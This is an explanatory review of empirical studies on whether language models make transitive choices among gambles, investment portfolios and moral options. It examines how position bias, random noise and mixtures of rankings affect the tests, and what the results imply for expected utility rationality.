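In three studies published between February 2025 and July 2026, language models chose between two options at a time, and their choices usually fitted a ranking. But the studies count failures to fit a ranking in different ways, and in each study a model could avoid such failures without comparing the options at all.

### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

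Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's Llama models: the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas developers train chat and instruct versions further to respond to users.

The models chose between gambles from five sets of five. Three sets came from Tversky's experiments, including the five gambles in the previous section. The other two came from a 2014 study of human choice by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober and have larger prizes. As the chance of winning goes up, the expected value rises from 7.42 to 9.33 in one of these two sets but falls from 9.33 to 7.42 in the other, because the prizes shrink faster. A model that maximised expected value would therefore choose better chances in the first set and larger prizes in the second.

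One of the Tversky sets seems to contain a misprint. The chances of winning are listed as 8/24, 10/24, 12/24, 10/24 and 11/24, while the prizes keep falling. If the models were given these numbers, three of the ten pairs in that set had an obviously better gamble.

The number of choices comes from combining every condition:

10 models × 5 sets × 10 pairs × 2 orders × 6 formats × 10 random seeds = 60,000

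The seeds control the randomness in a model's output, so its answers to the same question can vary. The printed list repeats one seed, so there may have been only nine different seeds. For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues combined the choices from the two orders, which gave 20 choices per pair. They then calculated one Bayes factor for WST, under which majority choices fit a single ranking, and one for MMTP, under which the model may switch between rankings, for a total of 600 Bayes factors.

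Only 11 of them fell below 0.316, the threshold for substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, and seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct alone. The way the prompt displayed the gambles made a difference:

| Chance of winning | Prize as a plain number | Prize with "dollars" | Prize with a dollar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage | 1 | 1 | 6 |

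Tversky's best-known gambles, which he designed to produce cycles, account for only one of the 11 failures.

Ten of the failures were violations of MMTP, and such violations don't rule out a single fixed ranking with occasional mistakes. The only violation of WST came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. So 299 of the 300 combinations of model, set and format gave no substantial evidence against a single ranking.

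That result is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold for counting a failure is strict. If all choice rates are equally likely at the start, the data must reduce the probability of WST from about 12% to below 4%. A model whose choices leaned slightly towards a cycle would probably not count as a failure.

The models also had no chance to reason. Song and colleagues ended each prompt with "I choose Gamble" and allowed the model only one token, the smallest unit of text that a model produces. They did this because some base models gave unusable answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote that it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither.

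### What always picking the first gamble would score

If a model always picks whichever gamble comes first, combining the two orders gives an even split for every pair. For example, it picks A all ten times when A is first and never when B is first, so it chooses A in 10 of 20 cases. This follows from the definitions, although Song and colleagues don't discuss it.

The model doesn't need to be this extreme. If it picks the first gamble with any fixed probability q, whatever the gambles are, then

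P(A, B) = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

These are the rates of a coin toss, which satisfy both WST and MMTP. A model that ignored the gambles completely would therefore pass.

If each gamble in every pair were chosen 10 times out of 20, the Bayes factor would be inconclusive for WST but would favour MMTP. The data would not show which gamble in any pair is more likely to be chosen, so the probability of WST would stay where it began, for a Bayes factor of 1. They would show that all the rates are near ½, well inside the range that MMTP allows, so the probability of MMTP would rise from about 5% to about 95%, for a Bayes factor of about 19 out of a possible 20.

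A model that always followed one ranking would instead have a Bayes factor for WST close to the maximum of 8.5. Its Bayes factor for MMTP would be lower, because choice rates near 0 and 1 lie at the edge of what MMTP allows.

Song and colleagues found that MMTP was consistently the better model for the base versions of Llama, and that WST did best only for Llama 3 70B Instruct. A language model would produce the base versions' pattern if it chose by position, was nearly indifferent between the gambles, or switched between rankings. The published results don't show how often each language model picked the first gamble, so they can't separate these explanations.

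This also affects how to interpret the lack of violations among base models. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have caused the violations by making the chat and instruct versions more variable. Another possibility is that the fine-tuned models responded more to the gambles. A model's choices can form a cycle only if it favours some gambles over others, and a base model that mostly followed position would have lacked the preferences needed to form one. Analysing each presentation order separately would help to decide between the two explanations.

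### Sets of three with "Indifferent" as an answer

Tak and colleagues asked models about every pair in a set of three options and measured the share of sets in which the answers were transitive. Their questions covered ethics as well as money, and they didn't always tell the model what to aim for. They took each model's most likely answer instead of sampling several, so their results don't show whether a preference was firm or marginal.

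The paper reports that models that generate reasoning before answering complied more with the four axioms, across model families and sizes. It calls the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded" because such models often fail basic requirements of rationality.

Reasoning probably makes choices between gambles more transitive because it lets a model calculate. In a separate experiment, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. The model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble where their expected values were equal. An agent that calculates one number for each option and picks the option with the larger number can't produce a cycle unless it miscalculates.

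Their example of a transitivity question is not about gambles, and arithmetic would be of little use in it. The model has to say which is morally better in each pair of these three options:

- telling a lie that saves a person's life
- telling the truth, which results in a person's death
- remaining silent, which results in a person's death

This set is hard to fail. Most people would say that the lie is better than either alternative. If a model gives those two answers, its three choices will be transitive whether it prefers truth or silence, so the set only tests models that don't rank the lie first.

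A model can also pass this test by giving the same answer to every question, regardless of what the options say. The printed questions list the lie before the truth, silence before the truth, and the lie before silence. A model that always answered "A" would therefore rank the lie first, silence second and the truth last. Always answering "B" would reverse that ranking, and always answering "Indifferent" would also be transitive. Always answering "A" would create a cycle only if the order of the options formed a loop, for example if the first question listed the truth before the lie.

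Tak and colleagues check for the effect of option order in their test of completeness, a separate axiom from transitivity. They ask each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and a model fails if its choice changes. A model that chooses by position would therefore score lower on completeness but might not on transitivity, so the two scores need to be read together.

Their results also show that a model's choices depend on the role the prompt gives it. Emotional instructions, such as telling the model to pretend to be afraid, slightly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger instructions lowered it further. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between an action that would certainly save one life and another that would save either three or five. It calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first because it reasoned that a frightened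 person would want certainty. The second action would have saved more people in either case.

### Portfolios described by return and risk

The most detailed scores come from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, in which Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models with reasoning switched off. Seven were open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

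The models chose between investment portfolios. A typical question offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely the return may vary, so a higher one means more risk. As in the Llama study, each model answered with a single token.

Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before checking for transitivity. They asked each question with the options in both orders and expressed the answers as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means about 73% and 4 means about 98%. They then took half the difference between the two orders, which removes any constant bonus for position.

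Suppose, for example, that a model's scores for portfolios X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0, and that it adds a bonus of 3 to whichever comes first. The table gives its log-odds for choosing the first option:

| Pair | Better portfolio first | Worse portfolio first | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| X and Z | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |

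All the log-odds are positive, so this model usually picks the first option even when it is worse. The last column still gives the order X, Y, Z.

The transitivity index uses three of these corrected comparisons. For portfolios a, b and c:

1. Compare a with b, and b with c.
2. If the two results form a chain, such as a over b and b over c, the set counts. Otherwise it gets no score.
3. Compare a with c. The set scores 1 if the result agrees with the chain and 0 if it completes a cycle.

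The index is the average over only the sets that count, which makes it stricter than a simple count of transitive sets. Random choices would be transitive in 75% of all sets but would score only 50% on the index, because many transitive sets contain no chain and are left out, while every cycle contains one.

These are the results, along with two other tests that Buchanan and Foster ran. A score of 1 is perfect in each column:

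| Model | Transitivity | Two identical portfolios | Adding a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
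| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |

Eleven of the twelve models made perfectly or almost perfectly transitive choices. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose choices formed a cycle in about one in seven of the sets that counted. The paper's discussion omits this result and gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

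All twelve models also favoured a portfolio whenever it had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. These easy comparisons made up a third of the transitivity test, which helps explain the high scores.

The third test measures whether adding a portfolio that is worse than two others changes the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. A score of 0.3, like GPT-4o's, means the odds change by a factor of more than five. A model can violate this condition, which is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, even when its choices between pairs are transitive.

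### Identical portfolios and near-ties

GPT-4o's choices were perfectly transitive, but it scored only 0.009 when the two portfolios were identical. The score is 1 if the model gives each label the same probability, and 0 if it always picks the same label. GPT-4o therefore picked the same label more than 99% of the time.

When the portfolios are identical, this does no harm, since the user gets the same investment either way. It is a problem when the portfolios differ but the model values them about equally. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orders, which means that position decided the choice:

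| Type of comparison | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Two portfolios of about equal estimated value | 42% |

Position bias therefore acts mostly as a tie-breaker, but it can still produce cycles in the choices that a user sees. The imaginary model in the earlier example picks X over Y if X comes first, Y over Z if Y comes first, and Z over X if Z comes first. The corrected test would score this model as fully transitive because it removes the effect of position before measuring the order. A user who asks each question only once gets uncorrected choices, which can form a cycle.

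The estimates suggest that, for Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect on choice as four or five extra percentage points of expected return. When Buchanan and Foster asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing, the figure rose to about 15. The estimated bias also grew in the three other small models they tested this way, though in one it switched to favoring the second position. This suggests that reasoning won't necessarily remove the influence of order. It doesn't contradict the finding by Tak and colleagues that reasoning improves compliance, because Buchanan and Foster didn't repeat the transitivity test with reasoning.

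Transitivity also varied with the wording of the prompt. The open-weight models scored between 0.89 and 1.00 across three versions. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.986 to 0.890 when the prompt used "select" instead of "choose" and described the task as comparing two portfolios.

### From an order to a utility function

Transitivity only requires that an order exists. Buchanan and Foster also tested whether a particular formula could reproduce it:

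V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse, though to different degrees. The formula gives a portfolio with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% the same value as one with 12% and 35% when β is about 0.0044. GPT-4o, with an estimated β of 0.007, should therefore choose the safer portfolio, and Qwen 3 14B, with an estimated β of 0.003, should choose the riskier one.

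For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in corrected log-odds. This is stronger evidence of an order than the transitivity index, because the same formula had to fit hundreds of pairs at once. It fit some of the proprietary models less well, especially Claude 4.6 Sonnet, although those figures come from sampled choices and a different measure of fit.

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a β they chose, and penalised cycles during training. With a β close to zero, the model's transitivity score rose from 0.994 to 1.000. With a β of 0.0045, it fell to 0.958 because five of the 120 sets that counted formed a cycle. Both versions had nearly stopped favouring one label for identical portfolios, with scores of about 0.99. So removing most of a model's position bias doesn't guarantee that every cycle disappears.

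### What each test can detect

The three studies handle order and repetition so differently that their scores can't be compared directly:

| | Song and colleagues | Tak and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in a set | Five gambles | Three options, some of them moral | Three portfolios |
| Answers per pair | 20 | One | Exact probabilities or repeated samples |
| Order of options | Both orders combined | Swapped in the completeness test | Both orders, with the bias removed |
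| "Indifferent" allowed | No | Yes | No |
| A model that always picks the first option | Passes | Passes unless the layout forms a loop | Gets no score |

The Llama study is the only one of the three with gambles designed to cause cycles, and it can provide positive evidence for transitivity. But its models are old, and the position of the options could explain some of its passes. The portfolio study gives the best evidence that models have an order based on the content of the options. It is less informative about Tversky's kind of cycle, because Buchanan and Foster didn't choose their portfolios to cause it.

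Only Tak and colleagues compare models with and without reasoning on transitivity. Their criticism of non-reasoning models can be reconciled with the portfolio scores because it rests on all four axioms, and a model fails one of these if it changes its answer when the options swap places. Buchanan and Foster removed that effect before scoring transitivity and reported it as a separate measure, on which most of their models did very badly.

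### Tests on newer models

A later study from the same research group as the Llama experiment looked at each presentation order separately. In *Do large language models rank moral values*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The study used six sets of seven violations, such as cheating or cruelty to an animal, with 21 pairs in each set. Each model saw every set in both orders, for a total of 60 tests.

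The researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. The results depended heavily on the definition:

| Requirement | Tests passed, all models | Tests passed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices fit one ranking (WST) | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| Every choice fits that ranking with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| Choices fit a mixture of rankings (MMTP) | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

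Passing 36 tests is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven options form a ranking. The low figure for MMTP doesn't mean that these models were much less consistent than the Llama models, because Wasson and colleagues counted any departure from the definition as a failure, however small, whereas the Llama study required substantial evidence.

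Four of the five models satisfied both WST and MMTP when their probabilities were averaged over all six sets and both orders. Gemini's averages passed MMTP even though it had failed MMTP in all 12 separate tests. Averaging can turn MMTP failures into a pass but never passes into a failure, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. Averaging could also have hidden MMTP failures in the Llama study, which averaged over two orders rather than 12 tests. For WST, averaging can create failures as well as remove them.

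These were moral choices rather than gambles. No published study appears to have tested whether the leading models of late 2026 choose transitively among three or more gambles when they can reason first. The closest evidence on newer models is *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Across 28 pairs of gambles, the models' choices often conflicted with the values they put on each gamble, even at the highest reasoning settings.

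## Why intransitive choices appear: noise, several orderings or presentation

A language model can choose in a cycle without having cyclic preferences. It may follow one ranking and make random errors, switch between several rankings, or respond to how the question presents the options. The difference matters because asking a question many times and taking the majority answer removes most random errors, but not a tendency to pick the first option.

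### Random errors around one ranking

In a random utility model, each option has a score, noise changes the scores a little every time, and the agent chooses the option with the higher total. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version in which the noise follows a bell curve. Option x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

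P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose an agent's scores for A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The agent then chooses A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% and A over C 92%. Its average scores never change, yet asking about each pair once produces a cycle about 10% of the time. With average scores of 4, 2 and 0, cycles appear only about 0.8% of the time.

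Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the two outcomes. They then fitted scores to some of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The chance of finding a cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each choice. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

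The low cycle rate is good evidence that the large models weren't choosing at random. It is weaker evidence that they had a precise ranking, because cycles also become rare when the options are far apart, as in the example with doubled scores. Some outcomes on the list are far apart, such as receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

In one part of the study, the researchers estimated a score for bets such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each bet's score with the average score of its outcomes. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, which transitivity alone does not. They were closer in more capable models.

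### Small improvements that lower the choice rate

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the same claim with options that are close together. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. In one example from MINT Lab's online summary, the original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life.

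The researchers compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, its rate of choosing the rung over a given alternative should never fall as the rung improves. If it falls far enough, the model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers the improved version A⁺ to A, A to an alternative B, and B to A⁺.

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-rung sequences had no fall. That share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell the rungs apart but didn't apply the difference consistently in other comparisons. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, became less likely to choose human happiness over saving one alligator when the happiness rose from the third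 rung to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

Larger models did not do consistently better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. It helped Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super much less, and it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

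The scores need careful reading, for three reasons:

- A fall from 90% to 85% counts as a failure, but the model still prefers the rung to the alternative both times. Only a fall from above 50% to below it produces a cycle of majority choices.
- As in the Llama study, a model that always picked the first option would pass, because its rate would be 50% at every rung. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its rates were also notably flat, and with reasoning on it showed a reliable trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of all.
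- The researchers calculated the base model's rates from its internal probabilities, so the tiniest dip counts against it. On a measure of how closely the rates follow a line without reversals, it came second of the 16.

The last point weakens MINT Lab's conclusion, in the online summary, that the base model's 10.1% strongly supports the view that base models are a blend of many possible personas, from which later training selects.

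Ajayi and colleagues found most failures in religion and personal freedom and fewest in questions about life and species. They argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across topics. But noise causes the most failures where options are close in value, so it could produce an uneven spread. The religion category also contains only one ladder.

Still, a single ranking with the same noise for every option can't easily explain the larger falls. If a model almost always prefers A⁺ to A, then A⁺ has the higher score and should beat B at least as often as A does. Chance variation between repeats doesn't explain the falls well either, because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, and most rates were close to 0 or 1. A difference between the two tasks may be a better explanation. To compare two rungs side by side, the model only has to notice which has more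 of one obvious feature, but human happiness and an alligator's life have no such common measure.

### Several rankings in one model

A model may instead switch between transitive rankings, as the mixture model (MMTP) allows. Take these three gambles:

- A: a 60% chance of $20, otherwise $3
- B: a 40% chance of $40, otherwise $0
- C: a 20% chance of $30, otherwise $6

Suppose a model compares gambles by the chance of the larger prize in 40% of its answers, by the size of that prize in 35%, and by the worst possible payout in 25%:

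| What the model looks at | Share of answers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the larger prize | 40% | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Size of the larger prize | 35% | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Worst payout | 25% | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Suppose a model answers from the ranking A > B > C 40% of the time, B > C > A 35% of the time and C > A > B 25% of the time. It chooses A over B in 65% of answers (40% + 25%), B over C in 75% (40% + 35%) and C over A in 60% (35% + 25%). The majority choices form a cycle, although every answer came from a transitive ranking.

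*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests for this kind of mixture in seven open-weight models. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs.

The researchers began by measuring how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity (SST). For every three items, ordered by how often the model chose them overall, they calculated how far P(A, C) fell short of the minimum that SST requires:

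Shortfall = the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C), minus P(A, C), or zero if this is negative

Choice rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 give a shortfall of 0.35. The researchers averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single ranking in which the choice rate depended only on the gap between two items' overall popularity. The actual average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task.

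Their conclusion that no single ranking can explain the choices, however noisy it is, is too strong, because their simulation gives every item the same noise. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ between items. Suppose an agent's scores for A have an average of 2 and a variance of 9, while its scores for B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.25. The agent chooses B over C 92% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time, a shortfall of 0.18, although its average scores never change.

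The researchers also repeated the test separately for each combination of four wordings and two orders. The excess shortfall remained in every combination, though its typical size varied from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from mixing different wordings.

Fixing the order doesn't remove a bias towards the first position, though, and that bias can cause a cycle even when the listing order doesn't form a loop. Suppose X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 2 and 4, the first option listed gets a bonus of 3, and the questions always list X before Y, Y before Z and X before Z. Then X beats Y 3 to 2, Y beats Z 5 to 4, and Z beats X 4 to 3. Pooling both orders would cancel a constant bonus, but the pooled test also combined the four wordings. Averaging over the two orders within one wording would cancel the bonus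 without combining wordings.

### How many rankings, and of what

To estimate the number of rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture with up to five components. In this mixture, each answer comes from one component, which has its own score θ for every item. With probability α the answer is a coin toss, and otherwise it depends on the difference in scores:

P(i, j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

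They report an effective number of components, which takes account of how often each one applies. Two components that apply equally often count as 2.0, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. These are some of the results:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
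| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The fitting procedure did not converge properly for OLMo on jokes or Qwen on moral dilemmas, so those two estimates are unreliable. Estimates close to five components are also doubtful, because the method recovered up to four well in tests on artificial data, but not five.

The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is the best evidence for several rankings, since a model that fitted only noise would predict new pairs worse.

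But the number of rankings doesn't track the size of the SST violations. Gemma 3 12B has one ranking for jokes, cities and half-lives, while GPT-OSS 20B has about two. Yet Gemma's excess shortfall was larger on all three in the tests with fixed wording and order. Something other than a mixture of rankings must cause Gemma's violations, possibly position bias.

The researchers describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" that holds several value systems. The moral dilemmas offer some support for this view. The largest component of human answers to the same dilemmas, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest component.

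The results on factual questions are harder to interpret this way, because a city's size doesn't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by size among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. Denver is the 19th largest US city. The researchers call this structured confusion, meaning that the model makes one specific error in some answers and a different one in others. Several components on a moral question could therefore reflect unstable beliefs about the people or situations described, rather than several sets of values.

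*Do large language models rank moral values* gives the mixture idea less support. As the previous section reported, 36 of its 60 sets of choices among seven moral violations fitted one ranking, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings (MMTP). This result also counts against score-plus-noise models. Drawing a noisy score for every option always puts the options in some order, so the choice rates of such a model must satisfy MMTP too, and most of the sets do not satisfy it exactly.

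### The order of the options

In the moral study, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the location of the violations, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six question sets. Eight of the 30 combinations satisfied weak stochastic transitivity (WST) in one order but not the other.

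In one of Grok's sets, the reversal almost inverted the ranking, moving physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. If the questions always listed the seven violations in the same sequence, a model that mostly followed position would produce this pattern and satisfy WST in both orders. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect consistency about position instead of moral importance.

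Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more favourably. They propose that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by picking the same label in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the orders also made the fitted scores predict other choices better.

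The example shows that position matters most when the options are close in value, which agrees with Buchanan and Foster's results on investment portfolios. But accounting for position doesn't fully restore transitivity. If GPT-4o also answered "A" both times at $3,100, as seems likely, it would be indifferent between the car and either amount, while surely preferring $3,100 to $3,000. The improvement in prediction isn't decisive either, since removing any bias unrelated to the options would improve prediction.

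### Risky choices under different presentations

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, studied how presentation affects choices between lotteries. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 against $3,500 for certain. They varied the order of the options, whether the sums were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. They also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payouts from each gamble. For comparison, 360 people in the United States made the same choices.

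The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that maximises its average payout, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, and their answers barely depended on order. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5 and were strongly sensitive to order, to gains and losses, and to the request for an explanation. Pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect, and often moved its choices further from the highest average payout than asking for one sentence did.

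Only some of these effects are inconsistencies. Reversing the order leaves the gambles unchanged, so a changed answer can't reflect a preference between them. But a gamble that loses $5,000 is a different lottery from one that wins it, and expected utility theory doesn't require choices between losses to mirror choices between gains. A list of payouts also carries less information than stated odds. One pair offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, a difference in odds too small for 20 payouts to reveal. Some change in behaviour is therefore reasonable when payouts replace stated odds, although the change was small for the leading reasoning models and dramatic for the conversational ones.

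The three pairs share no gambles, so Ge and colleagues could not test transitivity itself. But if a model's answers depend on how questions are presented, a cycle can appear when the three questions in a set are presented differently. Song and colleagues' results on Llama models also suggest that presentation matters, since most of the few violations they found involved one format for the odds and prizes.

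### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The experiment on choosing and pricing gambles that closed the previous section varied the type of question instead. It covered 28 pairs in which one gamble offered a better chance of a smaller prize, plus eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings, four models and ten repeats, this came to 25,920 answers:

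36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 2 settings × 4 models × 10 repeats = 25,920

In the main format, choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers to both questions would disagree half the time, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
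| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The models chose the safer gamble 29 and 20 percentage points more often than they priced it higher, which is the difference between the two rows. If random errors were equally common in choices and prices, the rows would match. Disagreement was also rare in the control pairs, so the models could compare gambles when one was clearly better. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same pattern, known as preference reversal, in people in the early 1970s.

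A reversal looks like a violation of transitivity. Let S be an 80% chance of $10 and R a 20% chance of $40. Suppose a model chooses S over R but prices S at $7 and R at $9. If each price is the sum that the model finds exactly as good as the gamble, then

S ≻ R ~ $9 ≻ $7 ~ S

which is intransitive. But the argument depends on reading the prices in this way. A question about price may draw attention to the amount of money to be won, and so raise the price of the gamble with the large prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The model might name $9 for R and still take $7 over R if someone offered it. Its choices would then be transitive, and only its prices would be unreliable.

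Offering the model a choice between a sure $8 and each gamble would settle this. If it chooses R over $8, $8 over S, and S over R, its choices form a cycle. If it takes the $8 over R, the price of $9 was misleading. The experiment did not include these choices, so it shows that models value gambles differently under two kinds of question, but not whether their choices are intransitive.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

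Asking about pairs in separate conversations, as these studies did, makes random errors and several rankings hard to tell apart. The rankings leave their clearest trace in how answers go together. In the example with gambles A, B and C, a model that used one of its three rankings for a whole conversation would never give three answers that form a cycle. If the same rates came from three unrelated answers, a cycle would appear 33% of the time:

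0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33

A good test would therefore use one wording, balance the order of the options, and collect answers both separately and in sets of three. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the cycle | Majority choices, with order averaged out | Three answers in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors around one ranking | One ranking | Occasional cycles |
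| Several rankings | Possibly a cycle | A ranking each time, but not always the same one |
| Position of the options | One ranking | Cycles that depend on the layout |
| A cyclic preference | A cycle | Usually the same cycle |

A weakness of the second column is that a model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to agree with them, and so appear to have already held a ranking that it made up during the conversation. To check for this, researchers could compare the choice rates in the two settings. If the model is only drawing one of several existing rankings for each conversation, the rate for each pair should stay the same. They could also repeat the questions with different wording to catch effects of presentation other than position.

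For gambles, presentation has the most direct support, because choices change with order and format and can disagree with the prices given. The evidence for several rankings comes from jokes, moral dilemmas and factual questions, and the ladder experiment used ordinary outcomes without stated odds. Tversky's five gambles would suit a test for several rankings, because a model could switch between favouring a higher chance of winning and a larger prize.

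## What passing or failing shows about expected utility rationality

A failed transitivity test could support any of these claims:

- The model draws the wrong conclusion from a user's stated preferences.
- The model's own choices are intransitive.
- The model is irrational.

A model that fails an inference test may still choose consistently for itself, so the two abilities need different evidence. In early 2023, ChatGPT, then running on a GPT-3.5 model, failed both of Tang and Kejriwal's prompts. But in a study by Chen and colleagues from the same year, cited by Andrews, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, and its choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function, more so than people's choices in comparable experiments.

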